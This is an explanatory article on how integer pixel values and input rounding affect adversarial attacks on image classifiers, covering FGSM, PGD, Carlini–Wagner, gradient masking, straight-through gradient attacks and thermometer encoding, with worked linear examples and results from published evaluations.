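# Integer rounding, coarse perturbations and apparent robustness to adversarial attacks

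## What may an attacker change when inputs are whole numbers?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual example, the attacker slightly shifts the pixel values in a photograph of a dog. A person still sees the same dog, but the image classifier outputs some other label. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers had shown by 2004 that linear spam filters had this weakness. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) then reported it in deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial example". A model is robust to changes of a given kind and size if none of them makes it err. Researchers mostly test for this by attacking the model and counting the inputs it still classifies correctly.

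Many models take inputs that can have only certain values. A pixel in an ordinary digital image holds a whole number from 0 to 255, a traffic monitor counts packets, and a malware detector may record only whether a program has some feature. Most attacks nevertheless work with real numbers. They may raise a pixel by 0.3, which an ordinary image file cannot store, and rounding the result to valid values often cancels the attack. The model then looks robust, either because no valid input near the original fools it or because such inputs exist but an attack built for real numbers did not find them.

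### Attacks and budgets

NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A model's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which is its derivative with respect to each input feature. A gradient attack uses these derivatives to choose how to change the input.

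*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms commonly used to measure the size of a change. The L0 norm is the number of features that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature. An attacker's budget is the largest change allowed under one of these norms, and the real-valued inputs within the budget form a ball around the original. The choice of norm matters a great deal when inputs are whole numbers. Under L2, changing one feature by 1 is the same size as changing a hundred features by 0.1 each, but only the first change keeps the inputs whole.

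The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),$$

so every feature moves by the full L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. On a linear model no other change within that budget does more harm. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error; at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, with pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, repeats smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one returns to the nearest point of the ball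 (the operation $\Pi$):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen wrong label, instead of working within a fixed budget. It minimises $\|\delta\| + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is zero or less exactly when the model outputs that label and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Because this minimum-distortion attack tends to stop as soon as the model errs, rounding the result to whole numbers can easily undo it.

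### Two settings that are easy to confuse

The grid is the set of valid discrete inputs, such as images whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The step is the distance between neighbouring values of a feature, which is 1 for such a pixel, or 1/255 after rescaling to the range 0 to 1. The admissible set contains the grid points within the budget of the original input.

The admissible set grows in jumps as the L-infinity budget increases. With a budget smaller than one step, it contains only the original input. A budget of 1.9 steps allows the same inputs as a budget of 1 step. With a budget of 8 steps, each feature can take up to 17 values, so a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 features, can have up to 17 to the power 3,072 admissible points, too many to check one by one.

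A step assumes that the values have an order. The definitions therefore work for pixels and counts, but some inputs have no order. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the example of a detector that reads the system calls a program makes. They ask whether writing a file is closer to reading a file or to writing to the system registry, which no norm on numbers can settle.

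A grid can enter the problem in two ways. In the first, the data format allows only discrete values, so the attacker must submit a grid point. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, argue that this is the realistic case for image classifiers. An attacker who knows a social network's tagging model can build a private copy and feed it any real numbers. To fool the actual service, though, the attacker has to upload a file in a format the service reads, and the pixels in that file are integers. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 inside the classifier still leaves only 256 possible values. Cropping and resizing can produce finer values, but they happen after the upload, where the attacker can't control them.

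Most of the research literature has assumed otherwise. Bonnet and colleagues went through 25 attack papers from two 2019 computer-vision conferences and found that 88% of them produced arrays of real numbers that were not images in this sense. They also quote the report on a 2017 attack-and-defence competition, which let the attacker choose the exact floating-point values that entered the model. They reply that an attacker with that much access would have no reason to respect the range from 0 to 1 either. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction. They call an adversarial example "real" if it fools the neural network and "integer" if it fools the whole classifier, meaning the network and the software that rescales valid images for it. They also define the norms on integer images, so the budget applies to the file that the attacker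 submits.

In the other setting the model rounds its own input, often as a deliberate defence. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, study such defences. The basic version reduces each pixel $x$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, to one of $k$ evenly spaced levels:

$$T(x) = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}.$$

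The attacker may now submit values finer than the model's levels, and needs only a point that $T$ maps to a harmful one. With two levels, $T$ maps 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1, so changing a pixel by 0.02 can change what the model receives by 1. $T$ never amplifies changes this way for an attacker who must submit points on the model's own grid, because every change between those points is the same size before and after $T$.

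Both settings can apply at once. When a model reduces 8-bit images to eight levels, the attacker must submit whole numbers from 0 to 255, but these are far finer than those levels, and the attacker can still exploit the thresholds between them.

### What a measured score contains

Take the case where the format forces the attacker onto the grid, and fix a model, a set of test inputs, a norm and a budget. Let $C$ be the robust accuracy over the continuous ball: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every real-valued point within the budget. Let $G$ be the robust accuracy on the grid, where the model has to be right only at every admissible point. Let $M$ be the measured robustness, the share that it still gets right after the attacks that the evaluator actually ran. Then

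$$M = C + (G - C) + (M - G).$$

This decomposition is useful because its terms have different causes. $C$ is the robustness the model would have with no grid. $G - C$ is the genuine gain from confining the attacker to the grid. $M - G$ is the apparent robustness, which comes from inputs that pass only because the attack missed a harmful admissible point. Suppose that out of 100 test images, 40 withstand every real-valued change, 55 withstand every admissible change, and 90 survive the attack. The score of 90 then consists of 40 points of ordinary robustness, 15 from the grid, and 35 that a better attack would remove.

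The grid's gain cannot be negative, because every admissible point lies in the ball, and a model that is correct throughout the ball is therefore correct on the admissible set too. The shortfall cannot be negative either, as long as the attack's final outputs are valid and within budget, since each output is then one of the points that $G$ covers.

That proviso can easily fail. Bonnet and colleagues point out that rounding erases an FGSM change of less than half a step and enlarges one of between half a step and a whole step. With an L-infinity budget of 0.6 steps, the only admissible point is the original image, so $G$ equals the model's ordinary accuracy. FGSM moves every pixel by 0.6, rounding makes that 1, and the enlarged change may well fool the model. An evaluator who counts this as a success has tested a larger budget than the one stated, and $M$ can fall below $G$. Leaving out the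 rounding has a similar effect, because the attack can then succeed with points that no attacker could submit. The evaluator has to check both validity and budget on the final, rounded input.

In practice, the evaluator can observe only $M$, not the other two quantities. Chen and colleagues define "robustness accuracy" as accuracy under the strongest possible attack, note that they cannot measure it directly, and estimate it in their own experiments by accuracy under the attacks they perform. This estimate may be too high because, as Carlini and Wagner note, attacks can give only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a lower bound requires a proof. For example, a measured score of $M = 90$ is consistent with either $G = 90$ or $G = 40$.

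### When the model does the rounding

The split needs another baseline when the model rounds its own input. Rounding then changes the model, while the attacker can still use the same ball of inputs. The natural comparison is between the robust accuracy of the unrounded model $F$ and that of the complete system $F(T(x))$, both over the whole ball. The difference is the gain from rounding, which can now be positive or negative. The attack's shortfall still adds to this gain, and it can be large for a gradient attack because the rounding step has zero slope almost everywhere.

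Chen and colleagues give a one-pixel example in which rounding reduces accuracy. The pixel value is near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other, and the defence rounds it to 0 or 1. Without rounding, a model that splits the classes at 0.8 classifies both correctly, even under small perturbations. After rounding, every image becomes a 1, so the model must give them all the same answer and gets one whole class wrong even without an attack. If the classes are equally common, rounding lowers accuracy at small attack budgets by 50 percentage points instead of raising it.

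Rounding can also provide provable protection. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) tests classifiers that read strings of bits, with and without a stage that rounds each input to 0 or 1. Because the original inputs are already 0s and 1s, rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5 per feature, whatever attack produced it. Under FGSM, the rounded models kept exactly their clean accuracy at perturbation budgets up to 0.3, where the accuracy of unrounded models could degrade sharply. At 0.5 the guarantee ends, and the rounded models' accuracy fell steeply. The paper rightly describes this as a property of the inference interface and does not claim that the learned representation resists attack in general. If the deployed system accepts only bits, an attacker cannot submit a change of 0.3, so the rounding adds no protection and the relevant measure is robustness to flipped bits.

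For photographs, the effect depends on how coarse the levels are. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces images to $K$ levels with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds each pixel and passes the rounding error to its neighbours. In a walkthrough of six attacked photographs, the classifier labelled all six correctly at $K=3$. At $K=6$ part of the attack survived, and at $K=20$ the rounding made practically no difference. The six photographs illustrate a tendency but are too few to establish a rate.

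### A linear example with 100 features

A small model shows how the terms of the split can differ. It reads 100 whole-number features and computes a score, the weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the model answers correctly as long as the score is at least zero. The input scores 3, and each feature can go up or down by at least one step.

An attacker who can change inputs by any real number does best by moving all the features together, each against the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if $n$ features each move by $\varepsilon$ and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. Here a move of 0.3 per feature shifts the score by 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, which brings it to the boundary, and any larger move crosses it. The L2 norm of this change is √(100 × 0.09) = 3, and no change with a smaller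 norm reaches the boundary. Rounding to whole numbers then removes each 0.3 change and restores the original input.

On the grid, the attacker can change each feature only in whole steps. One step in one feature lowers the score by 0.1, so 30 steps bring the score to zero and 31 make it negative. The attacker can change any 31 features by one step each, which gives an L2 norm of the square root of 31, about 5.6. No valid change has a smaller norm, because the square of a whole number is never smaller than its absolute value, so a total of at least 31 steps means a sum of squares of at least 31.

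| L2 budget | Real-valued attacker | Attacker on the grid | Minimum-distortion attack, then rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fails | fails | fails |
| just over 3 | succeeds | fails: at most 9 features can move | fails |
| 6 | succeeds | succeeds by moving 31 features | fails |

At a budget of 3, the squared changes can add up to at most 9, so nine features can move by one step each, and the score cannot fall below 2.1. The model is genuinely robust there, entirely because of the grid. At a budget of 6 the model is vulnerable, but the rounded attack still fails, and an evaluator who trusted it would call the input safe. The measured score for this input is 1 in every row of the table. That 1 comes from $C$ at a budget of 2, from $G - C$ just over 3, and from $M - G$ at 6.

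Comparing the attack before and after rounding does not distinguish the last two cases. In both, the attack succeeds with real numbers and fails once rounded, so the rounding gap (the share of an attack's successes that rounding destroys) is 100%, even though the model is safe in only one of them.

An attack that uses the whole budget can also fail after rounding. An L2 version of PGD with a budget of 6 moves each of the 100 features by 0.6. Rounding turns each move into a full step, which fools the model but raises the L2 norm to 10, exceeding the budget. For every budget from about 5.6 to just under 10, some valid inputs fool the model, but both rounded attacks miss them. The minimum-distortion attack's changes round to zero, while PGD's round up and exceed the budget.

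How much the grid protects also depends on the norm. Under L0, it gives this model no protection if the features have a wide enough range, because moving a single feature 31 steps is enough, and a real-valued attacker must also change at least one feature. Under L-infinity, the grid helps for budgets between 0.3 and 1. At a budget of one full step, all 100 features can move at once, which lowers the score by 10, and plain FGSM finds this attack without any rounding. Real networks can be just as vulnerable to one-step changes. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

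## Why does rounding so often undo an adversarial example?

One-step changes are enough to fool Inception v3, so valid adversarial images for it are not hard to find. Yet when Bu and colleagues attacked the same network with the Carlini and Wagner method that minimises the L2 norm, the attack fooled it on all 100 of their photographs before conversion to whole numbers and on only 10 afterwards. Most of the 90 failures were probably due to the attack, not the network. Rounding can remove most of a small change, and when an attack stops as soon as the network errs, losing even a little of the change can undo the error.

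### What rounding does to a change

The original image $x$ already consists of whole numbers, so rounding the attacked image has the same effect as rounding only the attacker's change $u$. If $R$ rounds every value to the nearest whole number, then $R(x+u) = x + R(u)$. Bonnet and colleagues use this to predict how large a change remains after rounding. They treat $u$ as a random vector of fixed L2 length $\rho$ that is equally likely to point in any direction. It has $n$ components, one for each colour value in the image, so $n = 268{,}203$ for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

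When the typical change spans several steps, the rounding error of each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2, whatever the change was. The average square of such an error is

$$\int_{-1/2}^{1/2} q^2\,dq = \frac{1}{12},$$

and the errors add up over the image, so the expected squared distortion after rounding is

$$E(D^2) = \rho^2 + \frac{n}{12}.$$

Rounding therefore increases large changes by a negligible amount. If the root-mean-square change is 7 steps, rounding raises the mean squared change from 49 to about 49.08.

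For small changes the formula fails, because the error now depends on the change. A value that moved by 0.2 has a rounding error of exactly −0.2, which cancels the move. Every value that moved by less than half a step goes back to where it started, and every value that moved by between 0.5 and 1.5 steps ends up one full step away. What remains depends on how many values moved by more than half a step. When $n$ is large, the individual changes follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s = \rho/\sqrt{n}$, so the share that gets past half a step is

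$$2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2s}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Bonnet and colleagues find that on photographs of this size rounding shrinks the change, on average, when the mean squared change $\rho^2/n$ is below about 0.08, and enlarges it above that. The crossover corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.28 steps. At that point about 8% of the values move by a full step and the rest return to their original values, which gives the same total size as before.

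The same size does not mean the same harm. Take a linear model whose weights follow a bell curve. The smallest L2 change that brings its score to zero is proportional to the weights, so the important features move most. Under the bell-curve approximation, rounding that change has these effects:

| Root-mean-square change before rounding, in steps | Values that still differ afterwards | Squared size afterwards, relative to before | Reduction in the score that survives |
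|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | fewer than 1 in a million | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 31% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 9.6% | 106% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 130% | 99% |
| 1 | 62% | 108% | 100% |

At 0.3 steps, the rounded change is slightly larger than the original but loses a third of its effect, because rounding removes many small, useful changes and puts about the same amount of distortion into fewer, larger ones. At 0.5 steps, almost all of the effect survives, but the squared size grows by 30%, so an attack that had used its whole L2 budget now exceeds it. These numbers are only a guide, because real networks are not linear and real attacks may concentrate their changes in part of the image. But they explain why one attack can lose nearly all of its effect to rounding while a modestly larger one loses almost none.

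FGSM's changes are all the same size, $\varepsilon$, so they all round the same way and the squared distortion becomes $n\,R(\varepsilon)^2$. This is zero when $\varepsilon$ is just below half a step, but rounding nearly doubles the L2 norm when $\varepsilon$ is just above it. Bonnet and colleagues saw this jump when they attacked ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 1,000 photographs. The rounded attack did nothing below half a step, and above it almost every image fooled the network. Between half a step and a whole step, the changes round up to a whole step, so the successful attacks exceed their stated budget. This matters less at larger budgets. For example, a common choice for handwritten digits is 0.3 of the full range, or 76.5 steps, which rounds to 76 or 77.

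### How much success did published attacks lose?

Users of attack software ran into this problem before anyone had measured it across many attacks. Bu and colleagues cite GitHub questions from people whose adversarial examples stopped working once saved as PNG files. The researchers read the papers and code behind 35 attack methods and judged that the problem affected 29 of them (one passage in the journal version counts 28). Many of these methods take their changes straight from an optimiser that works with real numbers, or use random noise or random update sizes. For 23 methods, the researchers found no setting that would let a user easily avoid the problem.

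They then ran 20 publicly available tools with default settings. If an attack succeeds on $N_v$ test images with real numbers and on $N_i$ after conversion to valid images, its rounding gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{N_v - N_i}{N_v}.$$

The gap can be large even for a weak attack because it is a share of the attack's own successes, not of all the images. The success rate of ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, fell from 58% to 6%, a drop of 52 percentage points but a gap of 90%.

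Of the 20 tools, 14 had a gap. It exceeded 50% for eight of them and 70% for six. The 20 include several verification tools, which try to prove robustness instead of attacking. Among the attacks, the results ranged widely:

| Attack | Model and images | Success before | Success after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | Inception v3, photographs | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-34, photographs | 100% | 23% | 77% |
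| NES-PGD | Inception v3, photographs | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| GenAttack | Inception v3, photographs | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| FGSM | LeNet-1, handwritten digits | 98.61% | 98.58% | 0.03% |
| BIM | Inception v3, photographs | 100% | 100% | 0% |

DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, moves towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. NES-PGD runs PGD with gradients that it estimates from the model's outputs, and GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small updates. The original version of BIM moves pixels by whole steps, so its output is already a valid image and rounding doesn't change it. FGSM lost only three of its 10,000 images to rounding at the default budget of 76.5 steps, and none once Bu and colleagues set the budget to 76.

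The table is a poor basis for ranking the tools. The target models differ from tool to tool, and some attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, while for others any wrong label counted. Bu and colleagues warn that comparing the tools may be unfair. Each result on photographs comes from 100 images, one from each of 100 classes, all of which four standard networks had classified correctly. With a sample that small, sampling error gives the 53% for NES-PGD a range of about 43% to 63%, though it could not explain a fall from 100% to 10%. The preprint dates from 2019, and later releases of the same tools may convert their outputs differently.

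The conversion method also matters. Bu and colleagues used each tool's built-in conversion and write that the default is to round down, not to the nearest whole number. The half-step rule doesn't apply to rounding down. If an attack lowers a pixel from 100 to 99.9, rounding to the nearest value restores the 100, but rounding down gives 99, so a change of a tenth of a step becomes a whole step. If the attack raises the pixel to 100.1, both methods restore the 100. Rounding down therefore enlarges small decreases, removes small increases and slightly darkens the image. The losses in the table are real, but they aren't a direct test of the formula for rounding to the nearest value.

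A more recent paper, *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compares the conversions directly by attacking several networks on 1,000 small colour images from the CIFAR-100 dataset. On Inception v3, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 24% of images after rounding to the nearest value, but on 89% after rounding down and 88% after rounding up. On ResNet-50 the three figures were 73%, 93% and 92%. This fits the account above, since rounding everything in one direction keeps roughly half of the small changes and makes them bigger. But it is hard to reconcile with the 10% that Bu and colleagues report for the same attack, if their conversion did round down. A gap measured in one setting evidently doesn't reliably predict the gap in another. The two tests used different images and attack settings, and neither paper isolates which difference is responsible.

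### Why Carlini and Wagner expected only slight damage

Carlini and Wagner, who introduced the attack most affected by rounding in the table, solve the problem over real numbers and then round to the nearest whole number. They write that this "will slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example". They add that rounding rarely affects FGSM when FGSM changes pixels by 10% of their range, but that they cannot ignore it because their own attacks make much smaller changes.

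When rounding spoils an attack, Carlini and Wagner repair the result by searching nearby valid images, changing one pixel value at a time. They say this search never failed, and their reported success rates all count the final, valid images. Bu and colleagues obtained their figure of 10% without the repair, so it describes a different procedure from the 100% in Carlini and Wagner's paper. Bu and colleagues later got the version with the search from Carlini and tried it with the settings he recommended for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They found that it greatly reduced the gap without increasing the distortion.

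The images differ too. Bu and colleagues trace the word "slightly" to experiments on MNIST, and the average distortions that Carlini and Wagner report bear this out. Converted from L2 norms into root-mean-square changes per value, they come to:

| Images | Values per image | Wrong label the attack must produce | Average L2 distortion, pixels from 0 to 1 | Root-mean-square change, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
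| MNIST digits | 784 | chosen at random | 1.76 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | chosen at random | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 268,203 | chosen at random | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet photographs | 268,203 | any | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Rounding to the nearest value moves each pixel by at most half a step. That is trivial next to the 16 steps of an average attack on an MNIST digit, but on photographs it is as large as the attack itself. This is partly because a photograph has 342 times as many values as a digit. An attack on a photograph with the same L2 norm as the average attack on a digit would average only 0.87 steps per value.

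The last row also falls well below the crossover of 0.28 steps. In the bell-curve model, rounding a change of that size removes more than nine tenths of its effect. The third row lies above the crossover, where the model predicts that nearly all of the effect survives. But Bu and colleagues, who aimed for particular wrong labels whenever a tool allowed it, saw the attack fail on 90 of 100 photographs, so the shrinking of small changes cannot be the only cause.

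### Attacks that stop at the boundary

The other reason is that the best attacks stop as close to the decision boundary as possible, because researchers usually rank attacks by how little they change an image. The Carlini and Wagner method has a setting, $\kappa$, for how far the score of the wrong label must exceed that of its nearest rival. Carlini and Wagner set it to zero, so the smallest lead is enough. Even a slight loss of effect, such as the 1% that the linear model loses at 0.5 steps, can then return the image to its correct label.

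One experiment by Bu and colleagues comes close to isolating this effect. Foolbox, a widely used attack library, has its own version of BIM, which by default also searches along the line between the original image and the adversarial one for the exact point where the label changes. With that search on and the same input settings as before, BIM's gap rose from 0% to 90%. The search improved the attack by the usual measure, because it reduced the distortion, but made it nearly useless for producing adversarial image files. The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from moving the result up to the boundary and how much from replacing whole steps with fractions, because the search did both.

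PGD normally keeps raising the loss until it runs out of iterations, so it tends to finish well past the decision boundary. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on an Inception v3 model, it still succeeded on about 98% of images after rounding to the nearest value, compared with 24% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. PGD's maximum perturbation was 0.3, or about 76 integer steps if pixels run from 0 to 1. Three other gradient attacks with the same limit, all designed to transfer between models, succeeded on only 85% to 86% of images after rounding on that model, so the size of the limit does not fully explain how well an attack survives rounding. The paper does not explain why these attacks did worse than PGD.

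Rounding also distorts comparisons between attacks. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed real-valued pixels on ResNet-18, they found the usual order, with Carlini–Wagner needing the least distortion, followed by an L2 version of PGD, repeated FGSM and then FGSM. Ordinary rounding ruined all four attacks at the small distortions where they had seemed most effective. With a rounding rule that takes the gradient into account, the order stayed the same but the differences became tiny. Much of the more elaborate attacks' advantage came from fractions of a pixel step, which image files cannot store.

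Rounding sometimes increases the distortion an attack needs instead of making it fail. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, argue that rounding had become an important issue because new attacks changed images so little. Their own attack moves along the decision boundary in search of the closest adversarial image. With 100 iterations on Inception v3, it always succeeded, but the average L2 distortion of the valid images was 1.43 when they rounded only at the end and 0.32 when they rounded after every iteration. The success rate doesn't reveal this more than fourfold difference, but a test at a fixed distortion budget of, say, 1 would, because many of the images from the first version would exceed it.

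### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

If rounding disrupts small changes most, it should help fragile models more than robust ones. Bonnet and colleagues compare two versions of the same classifier. ResNet-50 had ordinary training, while ResNet-50R also had adversarial training, which uses attacked images as well as clean ones. ResNet-50R is harder to fool but less accurate, classifying 69.1% of the clean test photographs correctly, compared with 92.7% for ResNet-50.

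For four photographs, they ran the L2 version of PGD against both networks, kept the smallest change that worked, and rounded it. The root-mean-square changes in the rounded images ranged from 0.23 to 0.33 steps for ResNet-50 and from 7.16 to 12.06 for ResNet-50R. An attack on ResNet-50 is thus close to the size at which rounding starts to delete it. For ResNet-50R, rounding adds less than 0.2% to the squared distortion, by the $n/12$ formula.

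Rounding undid all four of the larger attacks on ResNet-50 and three of the four on ResNet-50R, where only the picture of a zebra still fooled the network. These examples were hand-picked, with visible distortion, and are too few to give a rate, but they show that a change of many steps per pixel can fail after rounding if it stops right at the boundary.

When Bonnet and colleagues applied their gradient-based rounding rule to the same attacks, all eight images fooled their networks. On ResNet-50, these images had between 27% and 65% more distortion than the ones that ordinary rounding had produced. On ResNet-50R, the adversarially trained network, they had about 2% to 3.5% less. For each of the three failed attacks on ResNet-50R, then, a valid adversarial image existed closer to the original than the rounded image that failed, so the robustness that these failures seemed to show was not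 real. On ResNet-50, the integer grid may have given some real protection, but the extra distortion sets only an upper limit on it, because a better search might have found closer adversarial images.

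## Why do gradient attacks stall when the model rounds its own input?

In the attacks described so far, rounding happened after the attacker had found a harmful real-valued input. A model that rounds its own input disrupts the attack earlier, because rounding makes the gradient that guides the search zero. The attack then never leaves its starting point, even if harmful inputs are very close.

### A staircase has no slope

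The graph of $T$, the function that rounds a feature between 0 and 1 to $k$ evenly spaced levels, is a staircase. It jumps by $1/(k-1)$ at thresholds halfway between neighbouring levels and is flat everywhere else. Write $\ell(z)$ for the loss when the network behind the rounding receives the value $z$. By the chain rule, the derivative that a gradient attack needs is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\ell(T(x)) = \ell'(T(x))\cdot T'(x) = \ell'(T(x))\cdot 0 = 0$$

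at every point except the thresholds, where it does not exist.

Suppose a model rounds its single input feature to one of eight levels, and its network answers correctly when the rounded value is below 0.5. The input 0.48 rounds to 3/7, about 0.43, which gives a correct answer. The input 0.51 rounds to 4/7, about 0.57, which gives a wrong one. An attacker with a budget of 0.03 can therefore fool the model, but FGSM and PGD both return 0.48 unchanged because the gradient is zero and so is its sign. Many versions of PGD start from a random point within the budget, but with a zero gradient they stay there, so the attack amounts to one random guess. An attacker who estimates the slope from the model's outputs at two nearby inputs also gets zero, unless a rounding threshold lies between them.

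Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the gradients are zero or misleading while harmful inputs remain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partially.

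Even so, the idea that rounding protects a model by blocking gradients persists. *MOAT* (2026), which defends image models against attacks that make them waste computation, combines random transformations with rounding and presents the missing derivative as an obstacle for attackers who know the defence. Randomness does make an attack take more computation, because the attacker has to average gradients over many runs, but the missing derivative is much easier to get around.

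### Ignoring the rounding when computing gradients

Athalye and colleagues call their method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the model unchanged but computes the gradient as if a smooth function stood in place of the rounding. In the simplest version, the straight-through gradient, the substitute is the identity function, which has a slope of 1. Each iteration of the attack works as follows:

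1. Forward: round the current input $x$, run the network on $T(x)$ and compute the loss.
2. Backward: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's input at $T(x)$, and use it as if it were the gradient with respect to $x$.
3. Move $x$ along this gradient, return it to the budget if necessary, and keep the unrounded value for the next iteration.

In symbols, the attack uses

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(T(x)) \approx \nabla_z\, \ell(z)\big|_{z=T(x)}.$$

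In the one-feature example, the network's loss increases with the value it receives, so an attack with steps of 0.01 moves the input from 0.48 to 0.49 and then to 0.50. At 0.50 the rounded value jumps to 4/7 and the model errs. The attack has to keep the unrounded value between iterations, because the first step doesn't change what the network receives and it takes both steps to reach the threshold.

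The true rounding stays in the forward pass because the network can behave differently on unrounded inputs than the complete model does. Suppose the input is 0.45 and the network's decision boundary is at 0.47. Without the rounding, an attack would succeed at 0.48, but the complete model rounds 0.48 to 0.43 and still answers correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. However the attacker searches, the final test has to run the complete model, because a test without the rounding measures the robustness of a different model.

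Chen and colleagues use a smoother substitute in the backward pass. They compute the distance from $x$ to every level $c_t$, turn each distance into a weight that shrinks exponentially, and take the weighted average of the levels:

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t\, e^{-\alpha |x-c_t|}}{\sum_{t=1}^{k} e^{-\alpha |x-c_t|}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the sharpness of $g$. As $\alpha$ grows, $g$ approaches $T$, but the slope of $g$ away from the thresholds approaches zero. With two levels and $\alpha = 10$, the value Chen and colleagues chose for handwritten digits, the slope at $x = 0.3$ is about 0.35. With $\alpha = 100$, it is below $10^{-15}$.

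This soft assignment makes no difference to an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, such as the usual L-infinity version of PGD. The curve $g$ always rises, so it never changes the sign of a pixel's gradient, and both methods take the same step from any given point unless the slope is so small that the computer stores it as zero. Soft assignment can help an L2 attack, which also uses the gradient's size, because the slope of $g$ is largest near the thresholds and so concentrates the change on pixels that need little movement to switch levels.

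### Thermometer encoding

The best-known attempt to build a defence on discrete inputs had a better motive than blocking gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, so many tiny changes add up. Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed to break this linearity in *Thermometer Encoding* (2017). Instead of replacing a pixel value with a rounded number, they replace it with a string of bits. With $l$ levels, and in the notation of Athalye and colleagues, bit $j$ is

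$$\tau(x)_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > j/l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds (0.1 to 0.6), so its code is 1111110000. 0.69 has the same code, while 0.71 exceeds one more threshold and becomes 1111111000. Each bit has its own weights in the network's first layer, so the network can learn a separate response to each level instead of one proportional to brightness. This holds even with 256 levels, where the encoding loses no information. The code also preserves order, because distant values differ in more bits than close ones. In a one-hot code, which has a single 1 marking the level, all pairs of different levels are equally far apart.

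The bits have no useful derivative with respect to the pixel, so Buckman and colleagues designed their own attack. It represents each pixel as a weighted mixture of the codes within the budget, adjusts the weights by gradient ascent, then picks the code with the largest weight. On CIFAR-10, they ran it for seven steps with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8 pixel levels. Adversarially trained networks with thermometer encoding kept 79% accuracy, compared with a previous best of 50%.

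Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit's jump, in the backward pass only, with a ramp that starts rising at the bit's threshold. They then repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with the same budget:

| Model | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
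| Adversarial training alone | not applicable | 47% |

The last row comes from an ordinary gradient attack, since that model has no encoding to get around. So at least 50 of the 80 points in the second row were only apparent robustness. The encoding also seems to have done harm, because adversarial training worked better without it. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to resist the weak attack that Buckman and colleagues had designed for it, which did not prepare it for a stronger one.

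The grid itself offered little protection at this budget. The CIFAR-10 models used 16 levels, with thresholds 0.0625 apart, and an attacker who can move a pixel by 0.031 in either direction covers a range of 0.062. Except near black and white, almost every pixel value is close enough to a threshold for the attacker to flip a bit.

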